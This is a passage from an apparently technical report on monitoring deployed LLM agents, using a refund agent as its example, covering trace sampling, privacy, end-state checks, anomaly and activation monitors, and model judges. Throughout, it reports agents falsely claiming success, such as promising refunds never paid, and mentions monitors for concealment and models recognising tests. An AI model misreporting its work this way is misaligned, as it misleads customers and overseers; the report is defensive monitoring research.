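The simplest method is to decide at random, at the start of each run, whether to keep its trace. A 1% sample of the refund agent's runs would contain 1,000 traces and about 20 of the 2,000 silent failures. That is enough for a rough estimate of the overall failure rate, 2% give or take 0.9 percentage points. But a sample this small can miss a rare failure entirely. The illustrative ranking in the previous section had 60 skipped identity checks a month, and the chance that a 1% sample contains none of them is 0.99⁶⁰, or 55%. If a customer complains about a run, there is a 99% chance that its trace was not kept.

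The software also lacks the information to make a better sampling decision when a model call begins. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that should be available for that decision: the type of operation, the supplier, the model requested, and the server's address and port. None of them indicates whether a refund will fail.

Sampling after a run has ended works well for catching crashes. The software holds all the spans for a short time, then keeps every run with an error, every unusually slow run and perhaps 1% of the rest. But the kettle run had no error and, at 7.4 seconds, was not unusually slow, so it would have the same 1% chance of being kept as any good run. The real outcome is known only later, when the end-state check runs or the customer writes again. To select runs by outcome, the shop must first store every trace and delete some afterwards.

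Choosing which runs to store by their outcome also distorts the measured failure rate. Suppose the shop keeps all 6,500 runs flagged by the illustrative detector from the first section and 1% of the 93,500 unflagged ones. On average, the store then holds 7,435 runs, of which 1,604 failed, a rate of 22%. The shop can recover the true rate of 2% by counting each stored unflagged run 100 times, so it must record the probability of being kept for every trace it stores.

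Whatever the sampling method, the decision to keep or drop a trace should apply to the whole run. If each service samples independently, many of the stored traces will be incomplete, which makes the causes of failures much harder to find.

### Full text, redaction and privacy

A refund trace can contain the customer's name, address, purchase history and anything else they typed, including card numbers. It may also contain the company's secrets, such as the amount above which a refund triggers a fraud check. Holloran points out that a tracing supplier probably has looser access controls than the company's own database.

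OpenTelemetry describes three ways to handle such content. The default is to record none of it. A company can also put it on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers best suited to settings such as testing before release, where the volume is manageable and the storage complies with any privacy rules that apply. For live systems with sensitive data or large volumes, it recommends keeping the text in a separate store and recording only a reference on the span. Engineers could then see timings and errors, while only a few people could read the customer's messages. This third option looks right for the shop, although OpenTelemetry had yet to document a common way of writing the references. Content uploads should also run whether or not the trace is kept after sampling, so a company that keeps 1% of its traces may still be storing all of its customers' messages.

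Redaction, which removes or masks sensitive details, also hides some failures. If the software replaces every card number with "[card]", nobody can see that the agent refunded the wrong card. A better method replaces each number with a code computed using a secret key, so the same card always produces the same code. The shop can then compare the card on the order with the card on the refund without storing either number. When the software shortens long messages in the log, an engineer can't tell whether the agent received a complete tool result or a truncated one like those that misled the agents in Kaynar and colleagues' tests. Recording each message's original length lets the engineer tell the difference.

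Automatic redaction also misses some private details, so redacted traces still need access controls. Rao and colleagues cite research in which detectors of personal information mostly failed to pick up sensitive material in chatbot conversations. A customer who explains that the broken kettle was for a mother on dialysis has disclosed a medical fact without giving a name or a number. Rao and colleagues also relay a warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activity could help an outsider identify the user, even if the identifier in the log reveals nothing.

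### How long to keep traces

Operators need to keep traces for at least as long as a failure can go unnoticed. In the illustrative ranking, missing refunds went unnoticed for an average of 10 days, wrongful refusals for two months and skipped identity checks for three months. Deleting traces after 30 days would preserve the evidence of missing refunds but destroy most of the evidence of the other two failures, which were the most damaging. Even 90 days would be too short for many of the skipped identity checks.

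Privacy is a reason to keep records for less time. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. The shop could reasonably compromise by keeping the full text for six months and the rest of each trace, including the end state but not the customer's details, for two years. Nobody could then regrade last year's conversations by this year's standard, so a slow decline in the accuracy of the agent's explanations might go unnoticed. Keeping a small set of conversations with the personal details removed would allow some comparison.

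### Logs held by suppliers

The shop's trace covers only what happens inside the company. The model supplier logs each request, the payment provider records whether money moved, and a separate firm may run the chat window. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logs as the main obstacle to operational monitoring. They also cite the observation that communication delays make it impossible to record the state of every agent in a large distributed system at the same instant. Timestamps from two companies may therefore show events in the wrong order.

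Suppliers can't always share their activity logs. Rao and colleagues note that these may contain personal data that a company can't legally pass on without consent, and that confidentiality promises to business customers can also prevent sharing. The shop's best protection is to store each supplier's reference number on the relevant span, such as the ID of the model's response or the payment provider's refund number, so that it can ask about a particular event. Its contracts should specify how long each supplier keeps its logs, since a reference number is useless once the record is deleted.

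### Tool results and the agent's own account

A trace may contain several accounts of the same event, and they deserve different amounts of trust. In the kettle refund, the agent wrote in its closing message that $40 was on its way, but the tool returned "preview" and the payment provider's records contain no refund.

The closing message is the weakest evidence of the three because the model writes it from text already in its context, without making any new observation. The message can be wrong because a tool result was misleading or because the model misread an accurate one. A log of the message proves only that the agent produced it, as the false claims of success in Advani's tests showed.

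A tool result is better evidence of what happened than the model's own account because it comes from a system outside the model. It can still mislead, as when a payment service reports success for a refund that its bank later rejects. Checking the payment records after the run provides the strongest evidence.

Many models also produce reasoning before they act, and some suppliers return only a summary of it. The model generates this text the same way it generates the closing message, so a line such as "I have confirmed the customer's identity" doesn't show that any check took place. The trace shows whether the agent called the identity tool. Rao and colleagues report concerns that a model that detects it is being monitored could misrepresent its intentions, though for a refund agent an unintentional error is more likely.

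The agent's stated reasoning is still worth storing because it can suggest causes to investigate. If the text before the agent's closing message to the kettle customer reads "the refund has gone through", the model probably mistook the preview for a completed payment, and clearer wording in the tool's reply might fix that. If it reads "the refund still needs confirmation", the agent had apparently noticed the problem and promised the money anyway, which needs a different fix.

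## Automatic checks on every run

People can read only a small fraction of the refund agent's 100,000 monthly runs, so programs have to check the rest. The easiest programs to set up compare each run with fixed rules written in advance. Anomaly detectors take more work to set up. They learn normal behaviour from good runs, then flag runs that depart from it. Some of them read the numbers inside the model as it works, which only certain operators can do.

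### End-state checks

For the refund agent, an end-state check can be a short program that runs an hour after each conversation. It takes the order number from the trace, queries the payment provider for all refunds on that order, and compares their number, amount and card with what the policy requires. It has to send its own query because the reply the agent received may be the source of the error. For the kettle order, the query finds no refund even though the agent called the refund tool, so the run fails the check.

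The table gives a rule for each of the five types of failure ranked earlier. The monthly counts are illustrative. All the rules except the one for duplicate refunds need the trace, because they depend on what the agent did.

| Failure | Cases per month | Rule that flags it | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund promised but not made | 900 | Agent called the refund tool, but the provider has no refund | Promises made without any tool call |
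| Refund paid twice | 90 | Provider has two refunds for the same item | Little |
| No identity check | 60 | Agent opened the order before calling the identity tool | Runs where the agent ignored the tool's answer |
| Eligible customer refused | 450 | Agent refused because of the time limit within 30 days of delivery | Refusals that depend on what counts as damage |
| Unnecessary hand-off | 500 | Agent handed off a claim under $200 with complete records | Hand-offs for supposed fraud |

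Payment rules are the most dependable because they compare one number with another. Wrongful refusals are harder to detect because a program can count the days since delivery but can't easily tell whether "the lid won't close" describes damage.

Even a payment rule can raise false alarms. If the provider's records arrive two hours late, every refund from that period fails the check. Repeating each failed check later in the day would distinguish refunds that were recorded late from those that are missing.

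A check that stops running is more dangerous because it raises no alarms. Wu's system had a finished job that nobody had scheduled to run. The shop can guard against this by feeding the check a deliberately failed test run every day and confirming that it raises an alarm.

### Schema and row-count checks

An end-state check finds the missing refund only after the customer has read the promise. A schema check can catch it sooner because it tests each tool result on arrival against a list of required fields, their types and their permitted values. If the shop's schema for the refund tool requires a refund number and the status "completed", the preview meets neither requirement, and the scaffolding can stop the run before the agent writes its closing message. The preview would have passed a looser schema that required only an order number and an amount.

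Row counts can serve as a similar check for agents that process tables. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes an IBM system in which agents write and run code that transforms data in stages. After each stage, a monitor applies fixed thresholds without calling a language model.

| Measurement | Warning | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the number of rows | 30% | 90% |
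| Growth in the number of rows | 500% | none |
| Rise in the share of empty values | 20 percentage points | none |
| Time taken by one agent | 60 seconds | 300 seconds |
| Spending as a share of the budget | 80% | 100% |
| Revisions of the code | 2 | 4 |

If an agent joins a table of customers to a table of orders without matching them, every customer is paired with every order, but the result is still a valid table with sensible column names. Khurana argues that no language model examining its own output would flag this error, whereas a rule that checks the row count catches it immediately. "No model" is probably too strong, but this hardly matters because the rule takes so little time to run. Monitoring took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per task, out of an average total of 16 to 37 seconds.

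Khurana tuned the thresholds on 30 tasks, and they won't suit every job. For example, a correct program that turns a year of daily sales into monthly totals removes about 97% of the rows, well past the critical threshold. The system therefore gives each stage a contract specifying whether the number of rows should fall, rise or stay the same. But a language model writes these contracts, and if it misunderstands the task, it may write one that permits the mistake.

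A count would also have exposed the truncated data in Kaynar and colleagues' tests, where an agent reported the revenue from half of the rows as the total. A rule that compared the number of rows received with the number in the database would have stopped the agent.

### Limits on loops and spending

The refund agent's example limits of 20 steps, three minutes and $0.30 per run need only a counter, a clock and a price list. They are mostly useful for stopping the rare run that would otherwise continue indefinitely. They are less useful for finding silent failures, because an agent that announces a refund too early finishes quickly and cheaply.

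*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested such a limit by trapping an agent in a loop. The limit stopped the agent at step 10 in all five runs, whereas the agent had continued to step 30 without it. A loop rule should look for the same tool call with the same arguments, because successful runs also often repeat the same general kind of step.

### How fixed checks perform

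Dubey also provides the most direct comparison between fixed checks and a statistical monitor. The study covers 2,823 runs by agents built on four models: two sizes of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of them is close to the strongest models of late 2026. (The paper gives the number of runs with real tools as 770 in one place and as all 2,823 in another.)

One check recomputed the total in the agent's answer from its tool results. Another tested whether the agent had made every tool call the task required. Together they caught 96% of failures and flagged none of the 63 good runs. On the same runs, the statistical monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 11 good runs, or 17%.

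Dubey had written the checks after inspecting those failures, so the first test favored them. A second test applied the same checks to 120 new runs. They caught 93% of failures and again raised no false alarms, this time on 64 good runs. The result is convincing for tasks like these, where the required calls are known in advance and the answer is a sum, but a research agent with an open-ended question has no list of required calls to check against.

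Zero false alarms in 63 runs is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a check with a true false-alarm rate of 4.6% would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. At that rate, the refund agent's 98,000 good runs a month would produce about 4,500 false alarms. The evidence is much better for a third check, which tested whether each tool result had a shape that the tool can return. It flagged none of 1,825 good runs, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 0.2%. It caught 46% of the runs in which Dubey had corrupted the agent's context, nearly always within one step, and 44% of loops, but none of the other injected faults.

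If an alarm comes before the answer reaches the user, the system has a chance to recover. Dubey took 55 runs that the checks had flagged correctly, rolled each back to its last fact-gathering step and let the agent continue. A plain second attempt succeeded in 16% of cases. Telling the agent which check had failed, without giving it any figures, raised this to 45%. Adding the details of the finding, which often included the correct total, did no better, at 36%. Across all 120 runs, naming the failed check raised task success from 52% to 73%.

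If the refund agent uses this method, the system should check the payment records before letting it try again. Rolling back a conversation doesn't reverse a payment, so if the first attempt already sent the refund, a second could pay the customer twice.

A large weakness of fixed rules, as of Wu's audits, is that somebody has to think of each one. Anomaly detectors are meant to catch failures that nobody has described.

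### Adding up small signs

An operator has thousands of good runs but few confirmed failures, and future failures may not resemble past ones, so it makes sense to train a detector on good runs only. The detector scores how unusual each step is, and the operator needs a rule for when a series of scores should trigger an alarm.

The simplest rule sounds the alarm when any one score is very high. It misses an agent that goes slightly wrong at every step. The cumulative-sum alarm, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection, adds up small departures until they matter:

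S = max(0, previous S + *x* − *k*)

Here *x* is the score of the current step and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. S starts at zero, rises when a score exceeds *k* and falls when a score is below it. The maximum with zero keeps S from going negative, so a long run of low scores doesn't delay a later alarm. In this illustrative run, *k* is 0.5 and the alarm level is 4.

| Step | Score *x* | Calculation | S |
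|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0 + 1.4 − 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.9 + 1.8 − 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 2.2 + 1.1 − 0.5 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.8 + 2.0 − 0.5 | 4.3 |

The alarm sounds at step five, although no single score is extreme. A rule that required a score of 3 would never have triggered it.

This method takes time to raise an alarm. If every score were 0.9, S would grow by 0.4 a step and take ten steps to reach the alarm level of 4. Lowering the alarm level or the allowance shortens the delay but causes more false alarms.

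### A monitor that follows the run

Dubey's main monitor applies this alarm to agents. At each step it records three groups of numbers: a compact representation of the text, measures of how uncertain the model was about its words, and facts about the action, such as its type, its duration and whether it returned an error. An echo-state network, which has fixed random connections that retain a trace of earlier inputs, then predicts the next step's numbers from the steps so far. Only the network's output layer needs fitting, which took 1.7 seconds.

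The larger the prediction error, the higher the step's score. The monitor keeps a separate cumulative sum for each group of numbers, because a single average would dilute a change confined to one small group. It raises an alarm when any sum crosses a threshold, which is set so that about 5% of held-out good runs exceed it. Scoring a step takes about a fifth of a millisecond and collecting the numbers takes less than a millisecond more, so the overhead is negligible.

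A simpler detector scores each step by its Mahalanobis distance, which is how far the step lies from the average good step, adjusted for how the measurements usually vary together. It does this without using earlier steps in the run. Across 1,002 runs with an injected fault, the network detected 40 percentage points more failures than this detector when at least nine steps followed the fault, but only 9 points more when three or fewer did.

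Short runs are therefore a problem for the refund agent. In the kettle run, the preview arrives at the sixth of seven steps, leaving only the closing message. Dubey found the same problem in a public collection of other researchers' agent runs, where 61% of failures ended within three steps of the fault. The monitor ranked those runs fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.745. But at the threshold meant to flag 5% of good runs, it flagged only 4.8% of failures, no better than picking runs at random.

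Detection depends as much on the kind of fault as on its timing. The table shows the share of injected faults that the monitor detected in nine sets of runs. Some sets did not contain every kind of fault.

| Injected fault | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Repeating the same actions | 48% to 100% |
| A chain of tool errors | 17% to 100%, and at least 55% in seven of nine sets |
| Sudden change of goal | 66% to 86% in four of five sets |
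| Malformed data in a tool result | 5% to 50% |
| Wrong document returned | 0% to 20% |

The monitor is good at detecting changes in the agent's behavior, but it often misses bad data when the agent behaves normally. When Dubey added nine measurements of the content, such as whether a tool result resembles the request, detection of corrupted content rose from 28% to 59%. These measurements help detect off-topic documents and garbled text, but not a wrong number in the right format, which Dubey considers undetectable without an outside source to compare it with. A model judge in the same study caught every change of goal but only 18% of corrupted contexts.

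Such a monitor also has to be trained on the system it will watch, which counts against using it on its own. A monitor trained on a Qwen agent and moved to a Llama agent doing matching tasks had an AUROC of 0.527 and flagged 75% of good runs. Retraining it on the Llama agent's own runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. After changing its model, when it most needs monitoring, a team would have to collect good runs and retrain the monitor.

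Dubey also tested the monitors on failures that nobody had injected, by running 30 tasks with a setting that makes the model's choices more random. Eleven runs failed. The monitors caught one of three fabricated answers and ranked the failed runs no higher than the good ones. Even after retraining on runs with the same setting, they flagged 36% of good runs. Seven of the 11 failures were runs that had stopped without a final answer, and a five-line program that checked for one caught all seven without a false alarm. Eleven failures are too few to establish a detection rate, but they suggest that rates measured on injected faults overstate how well monitors detect other failures.

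### Looking inside the model

A language model represents the text it has read as long lists of numbers, called activations, from which it computes its next word. Activations may contain information that the text does not. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested this on silent failures in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*.

SILENT-Bench consists of runs on τ-bench's simulated airline and retail tasks. A program labels each run by comparing the final database with the one the task required, so a polite closing message doesn't affect the label. To find where a run went wrong, another program replays it and tests after each agent action whether the correct actions could still produce the required database. The first action that makes this impossible is the decisive one. Only 66 of 596 failed runs contained such an action. In the other 89%, the agent stopped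 or handed the customer to a person while the task was still achievable.

The detector uses trusted runs, meaning successful ones that the operator can recognise from later outcomes. For each step in these runs, it reads the activations just before the agent acts: 4,096 numbers for Llama 3.1 8B, the agent in the main test. It calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each number. A new step with activations *h* then gets the score

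*z* = √[ average of ((*h* − μ) ÷ σ)² over all *d* numbers ]

If there were only four numbers, lying 1, −2, 0.5 and 3 standard deviations from their means, the squares of these deviations would be 1, 4, 0.25 and 9. Their average is 3.56, and *z* is the square root of that, about 1.9. A run's score is the highest *z* among its steps.

The operator also sets the threshold using only trusted runs, with no labelled failures. They choose what share of good runs the detector may flag (10% in the main results) and set the threshold at the score that this share of trusted runs exceeds.

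Naagarajan and Streif compared this detector with signals that need less computation on 660 runs, 64 of which succeeded. When they scored a trusted run, they excluded it from the averages they compared it with.

| Signal | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activations | 0.787 | 0.708 to 0.857 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.652 to 0.777 |
| Repeated calls and repeated text | 0.670 | 0.592 to 0.750 |
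| Length of the transcript | 0.640 | 0.564 to 0.723 |
| Unusual order of tool calls | 0.619 | 0.565 to 0.670 |
| Similarity of the text to trusted runs | 0.551 | 0.480 to 0.624 |

Activations detected failing runs best. Step count came a respectable second and takes almost no compute, while a model judge did no better than chance. The study's main tests compared activations with transcript length and text similarity, not with step count, and the intervals for activations and step count overlap. The two scored almost the same on airline tasks (0.783 and 0.769), but on retail tasks activations scored 0.794 and step count 0.585. Activations therefore seem to be the steadier signal, because step count is useful only where failing runs are longer.

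Text similarity was also unreliable across simulated customers. Its AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when a different language model played the customer, while the activation detector's changed only from 0.781 to 0.810. A text detector tuned on one group of customers could therefore fail on another. The activation detector's AUROC also barely changed when failures made up 30% of the trusted set, which is reassuring for teams that can't be certain all their trusted runs succeeded.

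The activation detector did less well on the runs most relevant to the refund agent, those in which no tool returned an error. When Naagarajan and Streif kept only these runs, its AUROC was 0.624, with an interval from 0.523 to 0.720. Text similarity scored 0.582, and its interval included 0.5, which is chance level. Ordinary alarms also miss the failures in these runs.

Most of the failures in SILENT-Bench also differ from the kettle run. They come from a small model that completed fewer than 10% of its tasks and usually gave up. The refund agent did not give up and probably mistook the preview for a completed payment, so its activations may have looked much like those of a successful run. The closest comparison in the study is a set of arithmetic and financial questions on which the failures were confident wrong answers. The detector's AUROC on these questions ranged from 0.63 to 0.81 across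 seven combinations of model and task.

### Who can read activations

Only the organisation that runs the model can read its activations. An organisation that hosts a downloadable model on its own servers can record them, and using them to score a run takes about a millisecond and no extra model call. An organisation that rents a model through a supplier's API receives only text and perhaps some word probabilities. Dubey points out that it must either monitor observable steps or go without a monitor of this kind.

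Large developers read their own models' activations. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring. These probes are small classifiers that look for particular patterns in the activations. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic now has monitors in production based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text.

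*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains how one such translator works. One language model turns activations into a written description, and a second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which encourages descriptions that carry information about the activations. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. Because training doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

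Lindsey sees urgency because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. The written reasoning in a trace may therefore become a poorer guide to what went wrong. Yet Anthropic's interpretability team does not consider its monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

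The developers' monitors also have a different purpose, which is mainly to detect misaligned behaviour, such as unauthorised actions and attempts to hide them. A monitor that is good at detecting concealment may miss an agent's false report that it issued a refund if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone.

### Thousands of false alarms

Suppose the shop had a detector with 60% recall that flagged 10% of good runs. These figures are illustrative but close to what Naagarajan and Streif report for a combination of activations, text similarity and tool errors, which caught 63% of failures at the same false-alarm rate. The refund agent has 2,000 silent failures and 98,000 good runs a month, so the detector would flag

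- 2,000 × 0.60 = 1,200 real failures
- 98,000 × 0.10 = 9,800 good runs

That makes 11,000 flags a month, of which 11% mark real failures. Reading them all at two minutes each would take about 370 hours, more than two full-time jobs. Naagarajan and Streif calculate that their own detector's precision would be 25% if 5% of runs fail and 6% if 1% fail. Its precision was about 98% in their test runs, but only because most of those runs had failed.

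The table shows how precision improves as false alarms fall. Recall is fixed at 60%, but a stricter threshold would normally lower it, so the real improvement would usually be smaller.

| Good runs flagged | False alarms per month | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,800 | 11% |
| 5% | 4,900 | 20% |
| 1% | 980 | 55% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 92% |

Setting a threshold with a low false-alarm rate takes many runs known to be good. With only 64, each run is 1.6% of the set, so the operator can't tell a 1% false-alarm rate from a 0.1% one. The refund agent produces enough good runs to set such a threshold, as long as an end-state check can identify them.

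Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the scores to rank runs for human review rather than to decide which ones failed. A reviewer with time for 500 runs a month would read the 500 with the highest scores. Even among the 11,000 flagged runs, failures are more than five times as common as in a random sample.

The anomaly detector's precision falls when good fixed rules have already caught many of the failures. If end-state checks found all 990 missing and duplicate refunds in the illustrative figures, 1,010 failures would remain among the other 99,010 runs. A detector that caught 60% of those would find 606 and still raise 9,800 false alarms, so its precision would drop to about 6%. The shop should still run the fixed rules first because they find the 990 failures with little effort and leave fewer for reviewers to find. The remaining failures include wrongful refusals and others that depend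 on the meaning of the conversation, which payment records and distance from the average are not enough to identify.

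## Grading runs with a language model

Catching the failures that fixed checks miss mostly depends on interpreting what people wrote, such as deciding whether a kettle lid that won't close counts as damage. A model judge, a language model that grades another model's run, can read every conversation, but it is slower than simpler detectors. In Advani's tests, a judge took about four seconds per run, while a word-based classifier took about a thousandth of a second.

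### Setting up a judge

Vague questions such as "Did the agent handle this well?" tend to get vague answers, so it is better to use a rubric, a list of separate yes-or-no questions. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge for agents that operate web browsers and attributes roughly half of the judge's improvement to better rubrics.

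Some of the rubrics that language models first wrote contained requirements that the user had never stated, so good runs lost points. Others counted one mistake several times because their questions overlapped. When a single model call both wrote the rubric and graded the run, the model tailored the questions to what the agent had done. The improved judge writes its rubric from the task alone, before it sees the run. It also marks some questions as conditional. For example, a user might ask for organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones. The question about ordinary blueberries then counts only if organic ones are unavailable.

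For the refund agent, a rubric could include these questions.

| Question | What the judge needs to see |
|---|---|
| Does the policy cover the damage that the customer described? | Customer's messages, policy |
| If the agent refused, does the policy support the reason it gave? | Agent's messages, order data, policy |
| If the agent suspected fraud, does the order history contain a listed warning sign? | Tool results, policy |
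| Do the payment records contain every refund that the agent promised? | Agent's messages, result of the end-state check |

The judge should receive tool results and the end state under separate headings from the agent's own words, and should be told to trust these records over the agent's claims. Rosset and colleagues' judge gives screenshots priority over what the agent says. It also scores each run with and without the screenshots, to make claims that they contradict easier to spot.

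Each verdict should quote the passage that supports it. A program can then search the trace for the quotation and discard the verdict if it isn't there. This removes invented evidence, but a judge can still misread a real passage.

People then grade a set of runs. The team uses some of these runs to improve the judge's instructions and holds back the rest to measure its recall and specificity, because a judge will usually look better on runs that shaped its instructions. People should grade the runs before they see the judge's verdicts. When Rosset and colleagues showed annotators the verdicts and the reasons for them, the annotators changed 16.6% of their own judgements on whether a run had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. The judge had probably spotted failures that the annotators had missed, but some annotators may have deferred to it.

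The team has to repeat this comparison whenever the judge or the agent's model changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested judges on exam answers from two models, using an index equal to recall + specificity − 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The judge Gemma 4 31B scored 0.53 on biology answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 on those from Gemma 3 12B. On mathematics answers, its scores were nearly equal, at 0.67 and 0.64. A second judge, Mistral Large, showed a similar gap in biology, so the gap probably isn't due to the first judge being from the same family as one of the models. Changing the agent's model could therefore make an unchanged judge much less accurate.

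### Confident language and constant verdicts

Advani's study of false success, in which agents claim to have done things they haven't, is the most thorough test of whether judges can find silent failures. Five judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) graded simulated customer-service runs under five sets of instructions. Three of them also graded runs under a sixth set, which included the full task specification. The table shows the best AUROC for separating false successes from real ones. Sonnet 4.5 achieved it in every row.

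| What the judge received | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| The whole run | 0.576 |
| The run without the agent's closing message | 0.640 |
| The whole run and a checklist of five criteria | 0.576 |
| Only the customer's requests, the tool calls and their results | 0.605 |
| The whole run, with an instruction to go through it turn by turn | 0.590 |
| The whole run and the task specification, including the expected actions | 0.632 |

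No combination scored above 0.65, and some scored below 0.5. A more sceptical wording, which warned that agents sometimes claim to have finished when they haven't, did not help either.

Advani traced the problem to the agents' confident language. Three judges gave failed runs a failure score from 0 to 1. Their scores were 0.27 to 0.36 lower when the agent claimed success than when it admitted failure or handed the case over, although a perfect judge would mark both as failures. Removing the closing message helped only a little. The judge given the full specification was told which actions the agent should have taken and still did poorly, which suggests that missing information was not the only obstacle.

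When the best judge flagged 10% of runs, it found 13% of the false successes, while the word-based classifier found 72%. The two figures come from samples with very different shares of false successes, but adjusting for this raises the judge's figure only to about 15%. Combining the two detectors, with most of the weight on the classifier, raised AUROC from 0.834 to 0.855, so the judge added some information.

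Advani's second result, an AUROC of 0.54 on a benchmark of personal-app tasks called AppWorld, is much weaker evidence. That test contained 100 runs in which the agent falsely claimed success and 100 in which it reported failure, but no successful runs. A judge that correctly marked all 200 as failures would have scored 0.5.

A judge can also give nearly every run the same verdict. Naagarajan and Streif showed the full transcripts of their 660 SILENT-Bench runs to Mistral Small 24B and asked for a failure score from 0 to 100. It returned 100 for 640 runs and 0 for the other 20, and it gave all 64 successful runs a failing score. When they asked for a yes or no instead, it called 99% of the runs failures. About 90% of the runs had failed, so the judge's accuracy alone would have looked excellent.

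Even when a judge gives every run the same verdict, its confidence may vary in useful ways, so Naagarajan and Streif also ranked the runs by the probability the judge assigned to "failed". The AUROC was 0.433 (interval 0.358 to 0.501), which is no better than chance. On average, the judge assigned a slightly higher probability of failure to the successful runs than to the failed ones.

Success depends on the final database, which the judge could not inspect. Some of the benchmark's tasks require no change to the database, so a correct run can end in the same polite hand-off as a failed one. Naagarajan and Streif present this as the result of one judge with one prompt, not as the best the method can do. The result is a good reason to check how often a judge labels runs as failed before trusting anything else about it.

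Judges also tend to favour writing like their own. Wu cites 2024 research showing that language models recognise and prefer their own text, and Epoch AI found in November 2026 that recent models still preferred their own output to better human work. A team can reduce this bias by choosing a judge model from a different developer than the agent's model. That won't fix the other faults, since the judge on SILENT-Bench already came from a different family than the agent.

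### Where judges agree with people

Rosset and colleagues got much better results with their judge, the Universal Verifier. The table gives kappa and two error rates for this judge and two earlier ones on 106 browser runs that outside annotators had graded.

| Judge | Model | Kappa | Failed runs it passed | Good runs it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
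| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with one another, which ranged from 0.53 to 0.57. Using a newer model improved both older judges, but neither matched the Universal Verifier. On a second set of 140 runs, the newer model lowered WebJudge's kappa from 0.44 to 0.33. Most of the Universal Verifier's advantage therefore seems to come from its design. For each question in the rubric, it selects the most relevant screenshots and examines them separately, instead of giving the model everything at once.

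One reason this judge succeeded where Advani's failed is probably that a browser agent's screenshots often show the result directly, such as an item in a basket. A customer-service transcript may contain only the agent's account of the result. This difference explains the SILENT-Bench result well but Advani's less well, because Advani's judges could see tool results. The separate questions probably helped too, because Advani's judges had to give a single verdict on the whole run, even when they had a checklist.

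The runs also differed in difficulty, because Advani chose failures in which the agent sounded successful, while Rosset and colleagues' runs included failures of every kind, some presumably obvious. Advani's judges were older models, none close to the strongest of late 2026. Newer models may do better, but the gains from GPT-5.2 were modest, which is a reason to test that before relying on it.

Judges are more dependable when the text contains the answer. In another part of Advani's study, GPT-5 had to decide only whether an agent had claimed success or admitted failure, and it agreed with a person on 83.5% of 200 runs. A simple list of word patterns did better, at 91.5%. For the refund agent, a judge could reasonably decide whether "the lid won't close" describes damage under the policy, but the end-state check should determine whether the $40 was refunded.

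A judge that agrees well with people can still raise too many false alarms to be useful for monitoring. The Universal Verifier caught 92% of the failed runs in the table but also flagged 31% of the good ones. At those rates, it would correctly flag 1,840 failed runs in the refund agent's illustrative month and wrongly flag about 30,400 good ones, a precision of 6%. That strictness may suit a developer who wants to avoid rewarding failed runs, but a shop that has to read the flags needs a judge with far higher specificity.

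The human labels contain errors as well. Rosset and colleagues describe AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 browser runs with expert labels, on which no judge exceeded 70% precision. They reviewed 30 runs that the experts had labelled successful and judged eight of them failures under their own, stricter guidelines. Some disagreement between a judge and human graders may therefore come from an unclear standard for success.

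Building a good judge takes work. An expert at Microsoft spent three weeks and 32 experiments on the Universal Verifier, a judge with about 2,000 lines of instructions. An AI research agent that started without those instructions reached about 70% of the expert's level of agreement in roughly a day. When the agent started from the expert's best version, it improved on that version.

### Wu's observer

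Wu tried combining fixed rules with a judge in the personal assistant whose silent failures the earlier taxonomy described. The system was meant to catch output that turns an internal error into plausible prose, such as the invented crisis at Hugging Face. Wu calls it an observer because it reads the assistant's reports but never changes them.

The fixed rules run first. Each morning, five of them scan the reports for

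- error codes and other system messages in the text
- weak sources described in very certain language
- exact phrases from past fabrications
- forced comparisons between fields without a label for the strength of the evidence
- repeated filler and headings with nothing under them

A model judge reads the report only when a rule fires, so it costs nothing on days when none does. It checks whether the sources support each claim, whether the report answers a question nobody asked, whether it treats an error message as news and whether it lacks substance. The judge must quote its evidence word for word. A program discards any quotation it can't find in the report, and a verdict with no quotations left becomes "clean".

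Wu tested the fixed rules without the judge. They caught all six known patterns and raised no false alarms on four sound reports. When Wu disabled each rule in turn, the failure it guarded against went undetected, which shows that the rules were responsible for the detections. But they caught none of four new patterns, which included an invented conference acceptance and an error that the model had paraphrased, leaving out the error code.

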